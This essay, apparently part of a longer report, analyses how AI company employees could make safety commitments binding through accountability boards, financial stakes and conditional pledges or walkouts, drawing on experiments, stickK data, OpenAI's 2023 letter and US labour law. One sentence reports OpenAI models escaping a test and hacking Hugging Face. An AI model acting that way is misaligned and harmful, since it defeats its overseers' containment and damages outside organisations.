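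Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, which the researchers had drawn mainly from developers' online discussions, an earlier study and two recent scandals. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer could take source code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. None of the 29 students who had seen the code of ethics would take the work home, and only one of the other 34 would, so the code of ethics could hardly have improved the students' answers.

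On all 11 dilemmas, McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between participants who had seen the code and those who had not, among students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company description. But the study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of the others, and even this gap was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The study also measured what people said they would do, which is easier than doing it. Nobody in it had signed anything, so it is better evidence about the effect of reading good principles than about the effect of promising to follow them.

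Earlier research on codes also produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a 1996 study of computer misuse, which found that codes had little effect on information-systems staff and that people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. That finding matters to the argument about "support" because an employee who believes the customer is responsible for whatever happens to a model after the sale can agree with every word of a pledge and never find a reason to act on it.

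One result of the ACM experiment was more encouraging. One of its dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. When the researchers asked the 63 students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the scandal. None of those 19 had said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The students who knew the story may have differed in other ways, since that knowledge was not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that people recognise a wrong more easily when they know a real example of it. A new pledge on military AI could therefore describe Google's contract and state whether staying to work on the model would count as support. Some people who would sign a more general pledge would then decline, but readers would know more about what the signers had promised.

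## Giving outsiders the power to judge

The 2018 pledge had no observer. An employee can avoid this problem by appointing an accountability board when she makes her commitment. The hypothetical researcher's two observers could become such a board if they also had to judge whether she had kept her word, even if she would rather not hear their verdict.

No employee of an AI company is publicly known to have set up such a board, so anyone who wants one has to draw on arguments about accountability, studies of people trying to change their habits, and plans for review bodies inside companies.

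### A few judges or a crowd

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued for a small group of judges in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019). He was writing about powerful people and organisations, but his reasoning also applies to an employee. He argued that a large audience can only hold someone to the values that nearly all its members share, and that those are too crude for anyone who has thought hard about a difficult question. A large audience also misunderstands things. When an organisation tries to answer to the public, Habryka wrote, somebody misreads a statement, so the organisation says less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until only the press office speaks. He preferred a few trusted people who examine someone's conduct very closely, in a way that outsiders can see, as auditors and nonprofit boards do.

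This argument applies especially well to yellow lines. A crowd could check whether the researcher resigned after a particular release, but it could hardly judge her reasons for staying after the company replaced one test with another. To do that, it would need to know what each test measures and what work she would abandon by leaving.

Habryka also saw a danger in holding people to their stated principles. If others punish them for every change of mind, they will cling to a principle long after the evidence shows it is wrong. The security researcher with good reasons to stay would face this problem if a crowd judged her, because it would see only that she had promised to leave and hadn't. Three people who knew her work could hear her reasons and judge whether they were good.

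They might also be too kind to her. A friend who rules that the researcher has broken her word is telling her to give up perhaps $700,000, and will have to face her afterwards. Habryka warned that a group can be "too small or too memetically close", meaning that its members think so much like the person they are judging that they miss her inconsistencies. Nobody seems to have measured how lenient friends are in this role, but Habryka's essay gives a good reason to take the risk seriously. He thinks people form accurate opinions mostly where accuracy benefits them financially or socially, so someone can be very perceptive about one subject and badly wrong about another. If he is right, even wise friends may misjudge her, so the researcher needs judges who lose nothing by ruling against her.

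Such people are harder to find than it might seem. Her two observers used to work at the company and may still hold shares that they can't easily sell. Someone at an AI safety charity may depend on donors whose wealth is in the company's shares, and a friend at a rival company may want a job at hers. One resignation is unlikely to move the share price, so none of them would gain much from a particular verdict, but there is a greater risk that they have come to see the company as its owners do.

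An experiment on pollution auditors suggests how much the choice of judge can matter. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Under a trial system, auditors were assigned to plants at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. They reported much more truthfully. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the plants. The researcher could still copy that part by listing eight people she would accept and asking somebody else to draw three of them by lot. This would at least stop her from picking the three most lenient.

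Choosing complete strangers as judges would probably be a mistake. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change*, a systematic review of weight-loss programmes, found that written contracts worked best when the co-signer was a peer or one of the people running the programme, and that they did not work when combined with minimal contact. Dieters are very different from AI researchers, and only two of the studies followed people for long, but it seems plausible that a judge has more effect on someone who knows her and hears from her regularly.

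### How a board would work

On a panel of three, two members can outvote one who is too soft or too harsh, and the group is small enough for everyone to learn the details. The researcher might look for a former colleague who has sold her shares, a safety researcher who thinks poorly of the company, and someone from outside AI who is used to weighing evidence, such as a retired judge or a member of a hospital ethics committee. Each member would disclose once a year any shares, grants, job applications or close friendships that connect them to the company. The researcher's partner and relatives should not serve, since they share some of her income.

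The board could meet every three months, about as often as a company publishes anything substantial on safety, and any member could call an extra meeting with two weeks' notice. Its members may read anything the company has published or journalists have reported. The researcher can tell them what she has decided, and can explain why as long as she reveals no company secrets. They should agree not to press her for more, because people who knowingly obtain trade secrets from someone who had no right to disclose them can be sued themselves.

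It is better for the employee to ask the outsiders whether a condition in her commitment has occurred and, if so, whether she did what she promised by the deadline. They could agree on the answers even if they disagree about AI. For a yellow line, they would check that she answered the set question in writing, left her pay, shares and donations out of her answer, and dealt with the strongest reason for leaving. If she instead asks whether she should still work at the company, the meeting will turn into an argument about AI, and an outsider who dislikes the company will say no every time.

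The outsiders also need to be able to say that they can't tell whether a line has been crossed, and the researcher should decide beforehand how she will treat that answer. She could treat it as a crossed yellow line, which would require her to explain herself but not to resign.

| What follows a finding against her | What she loses if she still stays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The respect of three people | Nobody else learns that she ignored it |
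| A published finding | Her reputation with anyone who reads it | It may also worry future employers |
| Release of money held as a stake | A sum she fixed in advance | Members may not want to take a friend's savings |

She could use all three in order. The board would first tell her privately what it thinks, which gives her a chance to correct a mistake. It would publish its finding and release the money only if, after a month, she had neither resigned nor changed its mind. In the earlier model, with only a private list, she was still $80,000 short of having enough incentive to keep her word, even after she had cut the cost of leaving. She would therefore need to stake at least that much if nothing else changed, and more if she thought the board might let her off.

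### What stakes and referees have done for other people

The best experiment on a stake with a strict judge was about smoking. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines whose staff approached smokers in the street and offered a savings account to 781 of them, selected at random. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months, after which the smoker took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave it all to charity if they failed or didn't take the test. Most of those offered the account could also have a collector pick up their deposits each week.

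Only 83 people, or 11 per cent, signed up. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Fifty-four of them failed the test. Most of those who failed had given up long before, and by the halfway point only about one in ten of them was depositing anything.

Even so, the offer seems to have helped. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave a surprise test with nothing at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges are wide because the bank could not find everyone, so the results depend on assumptions about the missing people. The offer raised the number of quitters by roughly a third.

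That result is weaker evidence for signing a contract than it looks. An increase of 3.4 points among 781 people is about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the later test, and some of them would have quit anyway. The rest of the effect must have come from people who turned the contract down, or from chance. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that just hearing the offer may have changed what some people did. They also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the collector's visits, which gave smokers a regular reason not to smell of cigarettes. Two of them disclosed ties to stickK, a website where people sign contracts of this kind. Karlan was its president, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

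On stickK, users set a goal, report on it regularly and can name a referee or stake money. stickK's *How it Works* justifies referees on the grounds that users who report on themselves are tempted to claim success falsely. Jangra, Shah and Kumaraguru analysed 397,456 of these commitments in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (2024). Only 19 per cent had a referee and 29 per cent had a stake. Commitments with a referee did better, and the difference was too large to put down to chance, though the paper gives no single figure for its size. Each extra dollar staked per reporting period was associated with about a 5 per cent lower risk of failure.

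None of this shows that referees or stakes cause success, since people who ask for a referee are probably more determined to begin with. Jangra and colleagues also could not check whether anyone's reports were true. The same doubts apply more strongly to stickK's advertising claim that users are "300% more likely" to succeed if they stake money.

Users of the website lost $1.5 million by reporting that they had failed, and $4.2 million by not reporting at all. Some of those who didn't report may have met their goals and grown tired of the website. But people who are breaking a commitment often avoid talking about it, as the smokers did when they stopped making deposits. A board should therefore have a rule for silence. For example, it could treat the researcher as having broken her commitment if she misses two meetings in a row without explaining why.

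Leaving a job differs from quitting smoking in ways that mostly make a board's work harder. The bank could check whether someone had been smoking with a strip that took fifteen minutes, but nothing comparable shows whether a new safety test is as demanding as the old one. Smokers also saved money by quitting, and the average client staked about as much as six months of cigarettes would have cost. The researcher would give up several hundred thousand dollars by leaving, so a stake of a fifth of a month's pay would hardly affect her decision. Her contract might also run for ten years without anything happening, compared with six months for the smoker's, and longer commitments did worse on stickK.

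Of the 29 smokers who passed the first test, 15 failed the second. One woman told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking, and that she started again after the programme ended. The comparison is still somewhat encouraging because a resignation is hard to undo, so a board only has to hold an employee to her decision until she hands in her notice.

### Borrowing from a review body designed for Google

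During his campaign against the Pentagon deal, Turner sent Google's leaders a proposal containing the most detailed design available for judges who cannot give orders. He later published a version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. A body of seven senior employees would check government contracts against two standards, one on human control over the use of force and the other on mass profiling. Four would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with the government, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict. Google is not known to have adopted any of the proposal, so this design is also untried.

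The body could not block a contract. If it found that one broke a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could decide to go ahead, and whoever did so would have to explain why in writing within thirty days. The body could then repeat its objection. Each year, everyone working on the relevant AI systems would learn how many times leaders had overridden a finding, how senior those leaders were, and whether the body still disagreed, but not the contents of the findings. Google could change or close the body only after giving the same employees thirty days' notice and telling them about any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent Google from weakening the body as quietly as it had weakened its 2018 principles.

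Some of these features would suit one person better than others.

| Feature | In Turner's framework | For one employee |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that cannot block a decision | Leaders may proceed if they explain why within thirty days | Works well: she may stay, but owes the board a written answer |
| Yearly count of overrides | Staff see the number but not the details | Works badly: if she has one red line, a count of one gives away the finding |
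| Thirty days' notice of changes | Goes to all staff working on the relevant AI | Works if she names people who will receive the notice |
| Staggered terms | Two-year terms that end at different times | Works: one of three seats comes up each year |
| Recusal | Members from government-facing teams sit out reviews of their own team's contracts | Needs a reserve member, because two judges can tie |
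| Notice of resignation | A member who quits over the handling of findings tells staff why, in general terms | Works well, and costs almost nothing |

Several of these features depend on an audience. Turner could assume that thousands of Google employees would care how often their leaders ignored a warning. An individual has to find her own audience, which might be a dozen people whose opinion matters to her, or the readers of her website if she has made her commitment public. Without an audience, she could dismiss all three judges and nobody else would know.

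Turner also expected attempts to weaken the body without abolishing it. Under his rules, leaving a seat empty for thirty days, cutting the budget or restricting access to contracts counts as a change that requires notice. An employee's personal board can weaken in a similar way if its members drop out one by one and nobody schedules the next meeting.

He made one exception to the rule that the body only advises. Google would need its approval before removing the monitoring tools that detect violations, since every other safeguard relies on them. The researcher should make a similar exception. Her board would have no power to make her resign, but she would need its consent to loosen her terms, and she could not take back the stake on her own. With these additions, her agreement with the board might read:

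> Every three months, a board of three people who own no shares in my employer and do not depend on it for income or grants will decide whether any condition in my commitment has occurred and whether I have done what I promised. They will answer yes, no or cannot tell, and say what they based the answer on. One seat comes up each January, and the other two members fill it from a list I give them. If the board finds that I have broken my commitment, I will resign or answer them in writing within thirty days. If two members still think so after that, the board will publish one sentence saying so and release my stake. If I miss two meetings in a row without a good reason, or close the board without giving thirty days' notice to the people listed below, the board may treat the commitment as broken.

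If a company did adopt Turner's framework, its employees could also use it in their own commitments. Anyone assigned to a government project could ask whether the project met the standards. One possible answer is that it does not, but that leaders have overridden the finding. The company could not then require the employee to keep working on the project. If she had made an override the trigger for her commitment, she would not have to judge the contract herself.

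### What a board cannot see or enforce

Turner's reviewers would be entitled to read the contracts they judge, and would have at least four full-time staff and a fifth of their own working hours to do it. The researcher's board would consist of volunteers who mostly know only what she tells them. Even an honest person leaves things out, especially if she has persuaded herself that they don't matter. To help catch omissions, a board member could read the company's safety reports and press coverage before each meeting and bring questions. The researcher could also answer the same written questions every quarter, so that she would have to give a false answer to hide something. A colleague who still works at the company would be a poor judge, having the same shares and managers, but could confirm that her account is fair, as far as confidentiality allows.

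Secrecy is a harder problem. For classified contracts, Turner would have two or three members with security clearance examine the details and give the others an unclassified summary, which the others could ask a second cleared person to check. He argues that the company can circulate this summary internally because the summary belongs to it, but an outside board can't use that argument. The researcher's lawyer also couldn't avoid the problem by hearing the facts and reporting only that a condition had occurred. If the condition is that the company released a model without completing a listed test, confirming it would reveal exactly what the company wants to keep secret. Wording a hard trigger more precisely makes it easier to judge, but also harder to discuss because the lawyer's answer reveals more.

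No design solves this problem completely. She can choose triggers that leave traces in public documents, as the earlier advice on confidentiality suggests, but the worst conduct may leave none. She can also agree that the board may reopen any earlier period when new facts come out, as they often do at AI companies after a year or two through lawsuits, leaks or former staff. The third party would then have to keep her stake for some time after she left the company. A late verdict would not get her out of the job when it mattered, but if she expects one, she has less reason to rely on the conduct staying secret.

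Judges change too. Over five years a member may take a grant from one of the company's investors, become a close friend of the researcher, or get used to things that would once have shocked her. The board could then go on meeting with little effect, which was the complaint about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fixed terms and yearly disclosures help with grants and friendships. To catch a gradual change in standards, the members could write down at their first meeting how they would rule on five imaginary cases, then judge the same cases again each year before looking at their old answers. They might change an answer because they have learned something, but they would have to explain what they learned.

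The last weakness is enforcement, which money only partly solves. On stickK, people did better when a lost stake would go to an organisation they opposed, or to stickK itself, than when it would go to a charity or a friend. The researcher could therefore name a lobbying group that campaigns against AI regulation. But her judges would probably dislike the group as much as she does, and might look for reasons to rule in her favour rather than send it $80,000. A charity that nobody on the board cares much about would make their decision easier, although she would fear the loss less. The money should never go to the judges, because they would then profit from ruling against her.

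If the stake is too small, an employee could accept the loss, tell her friends that the judges had misunderstood the situation, and go back to work. The board could then respond only with its published sentence and the resignations of its members.

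## Pledging together with colleagues

Colleagues can make an employee's departure matter more to the company by leaving or stopping work when she leaves. An accountability board can't do that, though it can criticise her for staying.

When a researcher resigns, her company usually replaces her, possibly with someone less worried about the dangers. A comment in the forum discussion *Unions for AI safety?* points out that when people move to a company that takes safety more seriously, the companies they leave have fewer employees who care as strongly about it. An employee who foresees this may conclude that resigning would achieve nothing. If five hundred of her colleagues reason the same way, they all stay, even though the company could hardly have ignored them if they had left together.

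Some people do have an effect by resigning on their own. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that AI workers then urged their executives to pause development. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026) considers it obvious that such public departures work, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but thinks too many campaigners focus on telling people to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

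The timing suggests that Coxon mattered. But staff at several companies had been meeting since July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the executives may have been about to act anyway. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." Coxon had colleagues who already agreed with him and were ready to speak, which few people who resign can count on.

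### A promise that waits for others

A conditional pledge binds a signer only if enough other people make the same promise. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter similarly charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Union organisers often have to reach a threshold too. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, a Meta employee in London told Bansal (2026) that workers there needed only 500 sign-ups to gain recognition as a union.

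The earlier model shows why pledging with colleagues helps. Suppose the hypothetical researcher has promised to stop work for three months, and that she loses $700,000 if the company dismisses her for it, the same as if she had resigned. If she stops alone, the chance of dismissal might be 90 per cent. Her expected loss is then $630,000, slightly more than the $620,000 it would cost her to break a private commitment, so she keeps working. If fifty colleagues stop with her, the company will find it harder to dismiss them all. If that lowers the chance to 20 per cent, her expected loss is only $140,000, and she stops. The figures are invented and leave out the pay she would miss, but the example shows how acting as a group can make people more likely to keep a commitment without any new penalty for breaking it.

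A conditional pledge solves an assurance problem, in which each person wants to act if enough others do, but not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by continuing no matter what the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies this way, and some employees may be in the same position. A researcher who wants everyone else to stop while she finishes her own project could sign, wait for the others to walk out, and get promoted. The pledge suits people who already want to stop but are afraid to do it alone. To hold anyone else, it needs a further deterrent, such as published names or a stake they would forfeit.

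Very few conditional pledges have demanded a large sacrifice and then taken effect. The Free State Project is one of them. Its signers promised to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed, and it reached that number in February 2016. By 2022 about 6,000 people had moved, including those who went early, so roughly 70 per cent of the signers had not. Moving house for a political movement is more disruptive than spending three months away from work, but these signers had no employer who wanted them to break their word.

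### The May 2026 proposal

In May 2026 a participant on LessWrong proposed a conditional pledge for AI researchers. If N employees at each frontier company signed, every signer would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months. The participant named seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. He or she left N and K open, and suggested first surveying researchers to find out what would make them act. The pledge was modeled on a recent moratorium in biology, in which scientists agreed to stop trying to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

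To stop, signers could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse everything except safety projects.

A website would publish how many people had signed at each company, but under labels such as "Org A" and "Org B". The public would see that researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and signers would know when to get ready. But employees talk, and journalists would soon guess which company was which. Managers would also learn from the running total when to start making offers to their most valuable people.

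Checking identities is harder. Without a check, anyone could inflate the total. The obvious method is to email the signer's work address, but her employer may be able to read the message. The author had found no way to check identities without risk. A law firm could instead look at each signer's payslip and record only that one more person at her company has signed. She would have to trust the law firm, but that is probably easier than trusting an anonymous website.

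A signer could revoke her pledge if her circumstances changed, and would be expected to revoke it if she left the company. A rule like this seems necessary, but an unlimited right to withdraw could make the pledge fail just as the total approached N. Signers would then realise that they might have to stop work, and some would reconsider. The organisers could let people withdraw freely until the total reached 80 per cent of N and require thirty days' notice after that.

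The author expected many researchers to decline. They might lose their jobs, their reputations or, in some cases, their visas, and some can't afford several months without pay. Others think their own work is harmless or that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Staff at the Chinese companies might also face scrutiny from their government. One commenter doubted that a walkout would achieve much, since progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still needed their researchers but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect.

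According to the proposal, even a pledge that never took effect would be useful, because politicians could no longer argue that the industry would restrain itself. That seems optimistic. If a website showed for a year that twelve people at a company of several thousand had signed, opponents of regulation would say that the people who know the technology best aren't worried.

The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has launched the pledge or the survey.

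### How many signatures it takes

The proposal counts signatures, but how much a company slows depends on how many people stop work. Suppose the pledge takes effect at 50 signatures and each signer has a 70 per cent chance of keeping her word. About 35 people would then walk out. To expect 50 walkouts, the organisers need 50 ÷ 0.7, or about 72 signers.

| Signers at one company | Chance that each one acts | Expected number who stop | Chance that at least 50 stop |
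|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 35 | Almost none |
| 72 | 70% | 50 | About 60% |
| 79 | 70% | 55 | About 92% |
| 167 | 30% | 50 | About 54% |

The chance of getting 50 is only a little better than even with 72 signers, but about nine in ten with 79. At the Free State Project's rate of 30 per cent, the organisers would need 167 signers just to expect 50.

These calculations assume that signers decide independently, but each signer's decision would depend on what she expects the others to do. Suppose every signer is willing to stop only if she expects at least 49 others to do the same. If 50 have signed and she thinks a few will back out, she will keep working, and so will everyone who reasons like her. The number who stop could then be much lower than 35, perhaps zero.

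To reduce this danger, the organisers could wait until enough people had signed, then ask each of them to confirm within a week. Nobody would stop work unless at least 50 confirmed. If they did, each would know that at least 49 others had recently agreed to stop work, knowing the date. Some could still back out that morning, but they would be breaking a recent promise rather than one they had made a year earlier and half forgotten.

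### The least willing company

Under the May proposal, the pledge takes effect only when the company with the fewest signers reaches N. Two months later, the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. The number of signers from the main companies, reported in El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo*, gives an idea of what meeting the pledge's condition would mean.

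| Company | Signers of the letter | Would this reach N = 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 550 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 369 | Yes |
| Google | 202 | Yes |
| Meta | 73 | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, which the proposal calls xAI | 0 | No |

If all of these people had signed the conditional pledge instead, 1,194 researchers would have been ready to stop work, but none would have had to, even with N lowered to one. Signing the letter was also a much smaller commitment than joining a walkout would be, and the proposal would have needed signers at Alibaba and DeepSeek too.

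There is a good reason to require signers at every company. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts say no company can credibly slow down alone because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The requirement protects employees from holding back a careful company while a careless one overtakes it. But it gives a veto to the careless company's staff, who are the least likely to sign. People who worry about safety tend to avoid working there, and those who do work there may have more reason to fear their managers.

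A looser rule could require enough signers at any three of the leading companies, which could leave the others free to keep working during the pause. How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, they would still be behind or roughly level after a two-month pause, but well ahead after a year. A pledge that leaves some companies out should therefore ask for a pause long enough to attract governments' attention but too short to change which company leads.

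### Fifty researchers or one

Fifty people would be less than 1 per cent of the staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, going by the LinkedIn figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a review of the July statement. Whether losing them would matter to their companies depends on who they are. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that AI researchers have unusual influence because their skills take years to acquire and companies can't recruit replacements quickly. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, expects them to lose that influence if they succeed in automating their own work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models already wrote most of the code it added to its software.

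In his campaign against Google's Pentagon deal, Turner thought a few people had nearly all the leverage. He doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. He first planned to organise ten people who would be hard to replace, then decided he might need only Dean.

He also thought a group would be easy to split. If several senior employees threatened to leave, Google's chief executive could offer just some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would wonder how committed anyone else had been, decide that leaving alone was pointless, and stay.

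Some invented figures show how powerful this tactic could be. Suppose that one irreplaceable person can stop a deal by leaving, and that any six of ten less important people can also stop it by leaving. Each person has a 70 per cent chance of leaving at first, and bonuses cut that to 40 per cent.

| Who has to leave | Chance of success before the bonuses | Chance of success after them |
|---|---|---|
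| One irreplaceable person | 70% | 40% |
| At least six of the ten | 85% | 17% |

At first the group is more likely to succeed than a single person, because it can lose four members and still succeed. After the bonuses, it is less than half as likely to succeed. The company would have to pay ten bonuses instead of one, but at Turner's figure they would total $150 million, which Google could easily afford.

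The drawback of relying on one person is that he may say no. Turner had not relied entirely on Dean. Several other senior employees had signalled that they would take a stand if Dean did. This was a small conditional pledge with a named person as its threshold. Dean did not act as Turner hoped, so the condition for the others to act was not met.

Signers could protect a larger group by agreeing to tell one another about any offer they receive to stay. A bonus weakens a pledge mainly by making signers doubt one another. If everyone knew that two people had accepted and eight had refused, the eight could still go ahead. In the United States, most employees who aren't supervisors have a legal right to discuss their pay with colleagues, even if their contract says otherwise, but the largest offers often go to supervisors.

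### How OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive

Turner's argument has to account for the largest threatened walkout in the industry, in which employees did not split. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By Monday, about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and its members stepped down. The number of signatories soon passed 700. Ilya Sutskever signed, although he had taken part in the dismissal as a board member. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board.

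The letter had no formal threshold, but the rising number of signatures had a similar effect, because anyone who signed on Monday afternoon already knew that most of their colleagues had signed.

Signing also put employees at little financial risk. Microsoft had agreed to set up a new research group under Altman and promised jobs there to everyone at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer said it would match their pay. In the terms of the model, this cut the cost of leaving almost to nothing. Staying could have been expensive, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. The board could not have split the group with bonuses, since any money it could offer would have been worth more with Altman back.

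The episode shows that AI staff can organise almost a whole company over a weekend and reverse a decision in five days. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so over an ethical limit. The signers accused the board's members of being unfit to oversee the company, but the outcome they demanded was also the best one for them financially. An employee who leaves because her company has released a dangerous model would usually have to give up shares, and no rival would have promised to hire all her colleagues within days. Nobody had to resign in 2023, so the number of signatures does not show how many would have left. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign.

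People planning an ethical walkout could still copy the preparation. A fund would need $5 million to replace $100,000 of pay for each of fifty people during a three-month stoppage, which several AI safety donors could afford. The fund would not replace the unvested shares employees would lose if the company dismissed them. A rival company could offer them jobs, as Microsoft did, but it would then profit from the walkout, and AI progress might not slow.

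### What other joint actions asked of their signers

The OpenAI letter at least threatened resignation. The best-known staff campaigns over ethics have asked their signers for much less.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven, its contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and to promise never to build technology for war. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that they also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting. About a dozen people resigned, but they did so individually. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

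The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. *AI safety has 12 months left* reports that the letter gathered hundreds of signatures across Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic's limits on military use. The signers told their own leaders where they stood but did not promise to do anything if those leaders gave way. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that same week. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified work, again without saying what they would do if it didn't, and Google reached its own deal within days.

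| Joint action | What it asked for | What signers promised to do if they were refused | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | An end to one contract and to all work on weapons | Nothing | Google let the contract lapse |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | That Google and OpenAI support Anthropic's limits | Nothing | OpenAI signed a deal within days and Google in April |
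| Letter from Google staff, April 2026 | That Google refuse classified work | Nothing | Google went ahead |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to control the speed of AI research | Nothing | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September 2026 | Stronger safeguards, and companies that keep their promises | No published pledge | It was advising employees in November |

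A petition can succeed without any personal promise, as the Maven protest did in 2018. But Google was then giving up only one modest contract, and its managers feared that protesters would quit. By 2026, signatures alone were no longer enough. Google was competing with several companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had just punished the one company that refused. A conditional promise to stop work might have made the later letters harder to ignore, although far fewer people would have signed them.

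*Pacing the Frontier* shows that organisers can attract many signers by asking little of them. More than 1,200 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the list made on the day of publication has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026). People could sign while disagreeing about almost everything else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions a Google employee who thinks that deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. Leo Gao, whose pledge for safety staff asks much more of people, signed because he thinks no company will stop alone. An employee takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed, so the total is weak evidence of how many would stop work against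 his wishes.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff comes closest to organising joint commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's resignation. She suggested that people wondering whether to leave also ask how to use their leverage if they stayed. The coalition wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". In November, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* reported that the coalition was supporting interested staff and looking into ways to do more. It has not published any conditions under which its members will stop work or leave, and may have good reasons to settle them in private first.

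British staff of Google DeepMind took a more formal step in May 2026 when they voted to unionise, partly because of the Pentagon deal. Lovely calls this a first for a frontier AI company. A union can bargain for years and call a strike if bargaining fails, so it doesn't need to specify in advance everything that would trigger one. But its members have usually joined for many different reasons. The 1,600 Meta employees who signed a petition that spring were objecting to the company recording their computer use to train AI models, and some of them might not give up a day's pay over a missing safety test.

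### How American law treats joint action

American employees do not need a recognised union to act together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and two people are usually enough. In 1959 seven machinists in Baltimore, who had no union, walked out of their workshop after the heating failed on a bitterly cold day, and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the Act protected them.

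The cold workshop was plainly a working condition, but a model's ability to help make weapons probably isn't. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that workers can strike over a danger unrelated to their workplace, but the company may then fire them for it. Arguing that the end of the world would worsen working conditions doesn't help, because the harm wouldn't be specific to the workplace. Some safety demands do qualify, or at least might, such as protection for whistleblowers, enough staff on the safety team, and limits on automating the researchers' own jobs.

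| What employees do together | Usual position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Discuss pay, make demands or form a group | Protected if it concerns their work |
| Stop all work over their working conditions | The company may not fire them, but may hire permanent replacements |
| Stop all work over the company's products or customers | Probably not protected |
| Come to work but refuse some assignments | Generally not protected |
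| Resign | Lawful, but they have no right to return |

Strikers who have been permanently replaced have a claim on later vacancies, unlike people who have resigned. One option in the May proposal is to come to work but do only safety projects. American labour law generally treats this as a partial strike, for which the company can dismiss people (see the fourth row). A complete walkout over working conditions is safer, even though working only on safety may look milder.

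The Act also excludes supervisors, which broadly means people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or assign work to others. Many senior researchers lead teams and so might be excluded, and a chief scientist certainly would be. The few people Turner thought Google could not replace would therefore have had the least legal protection.

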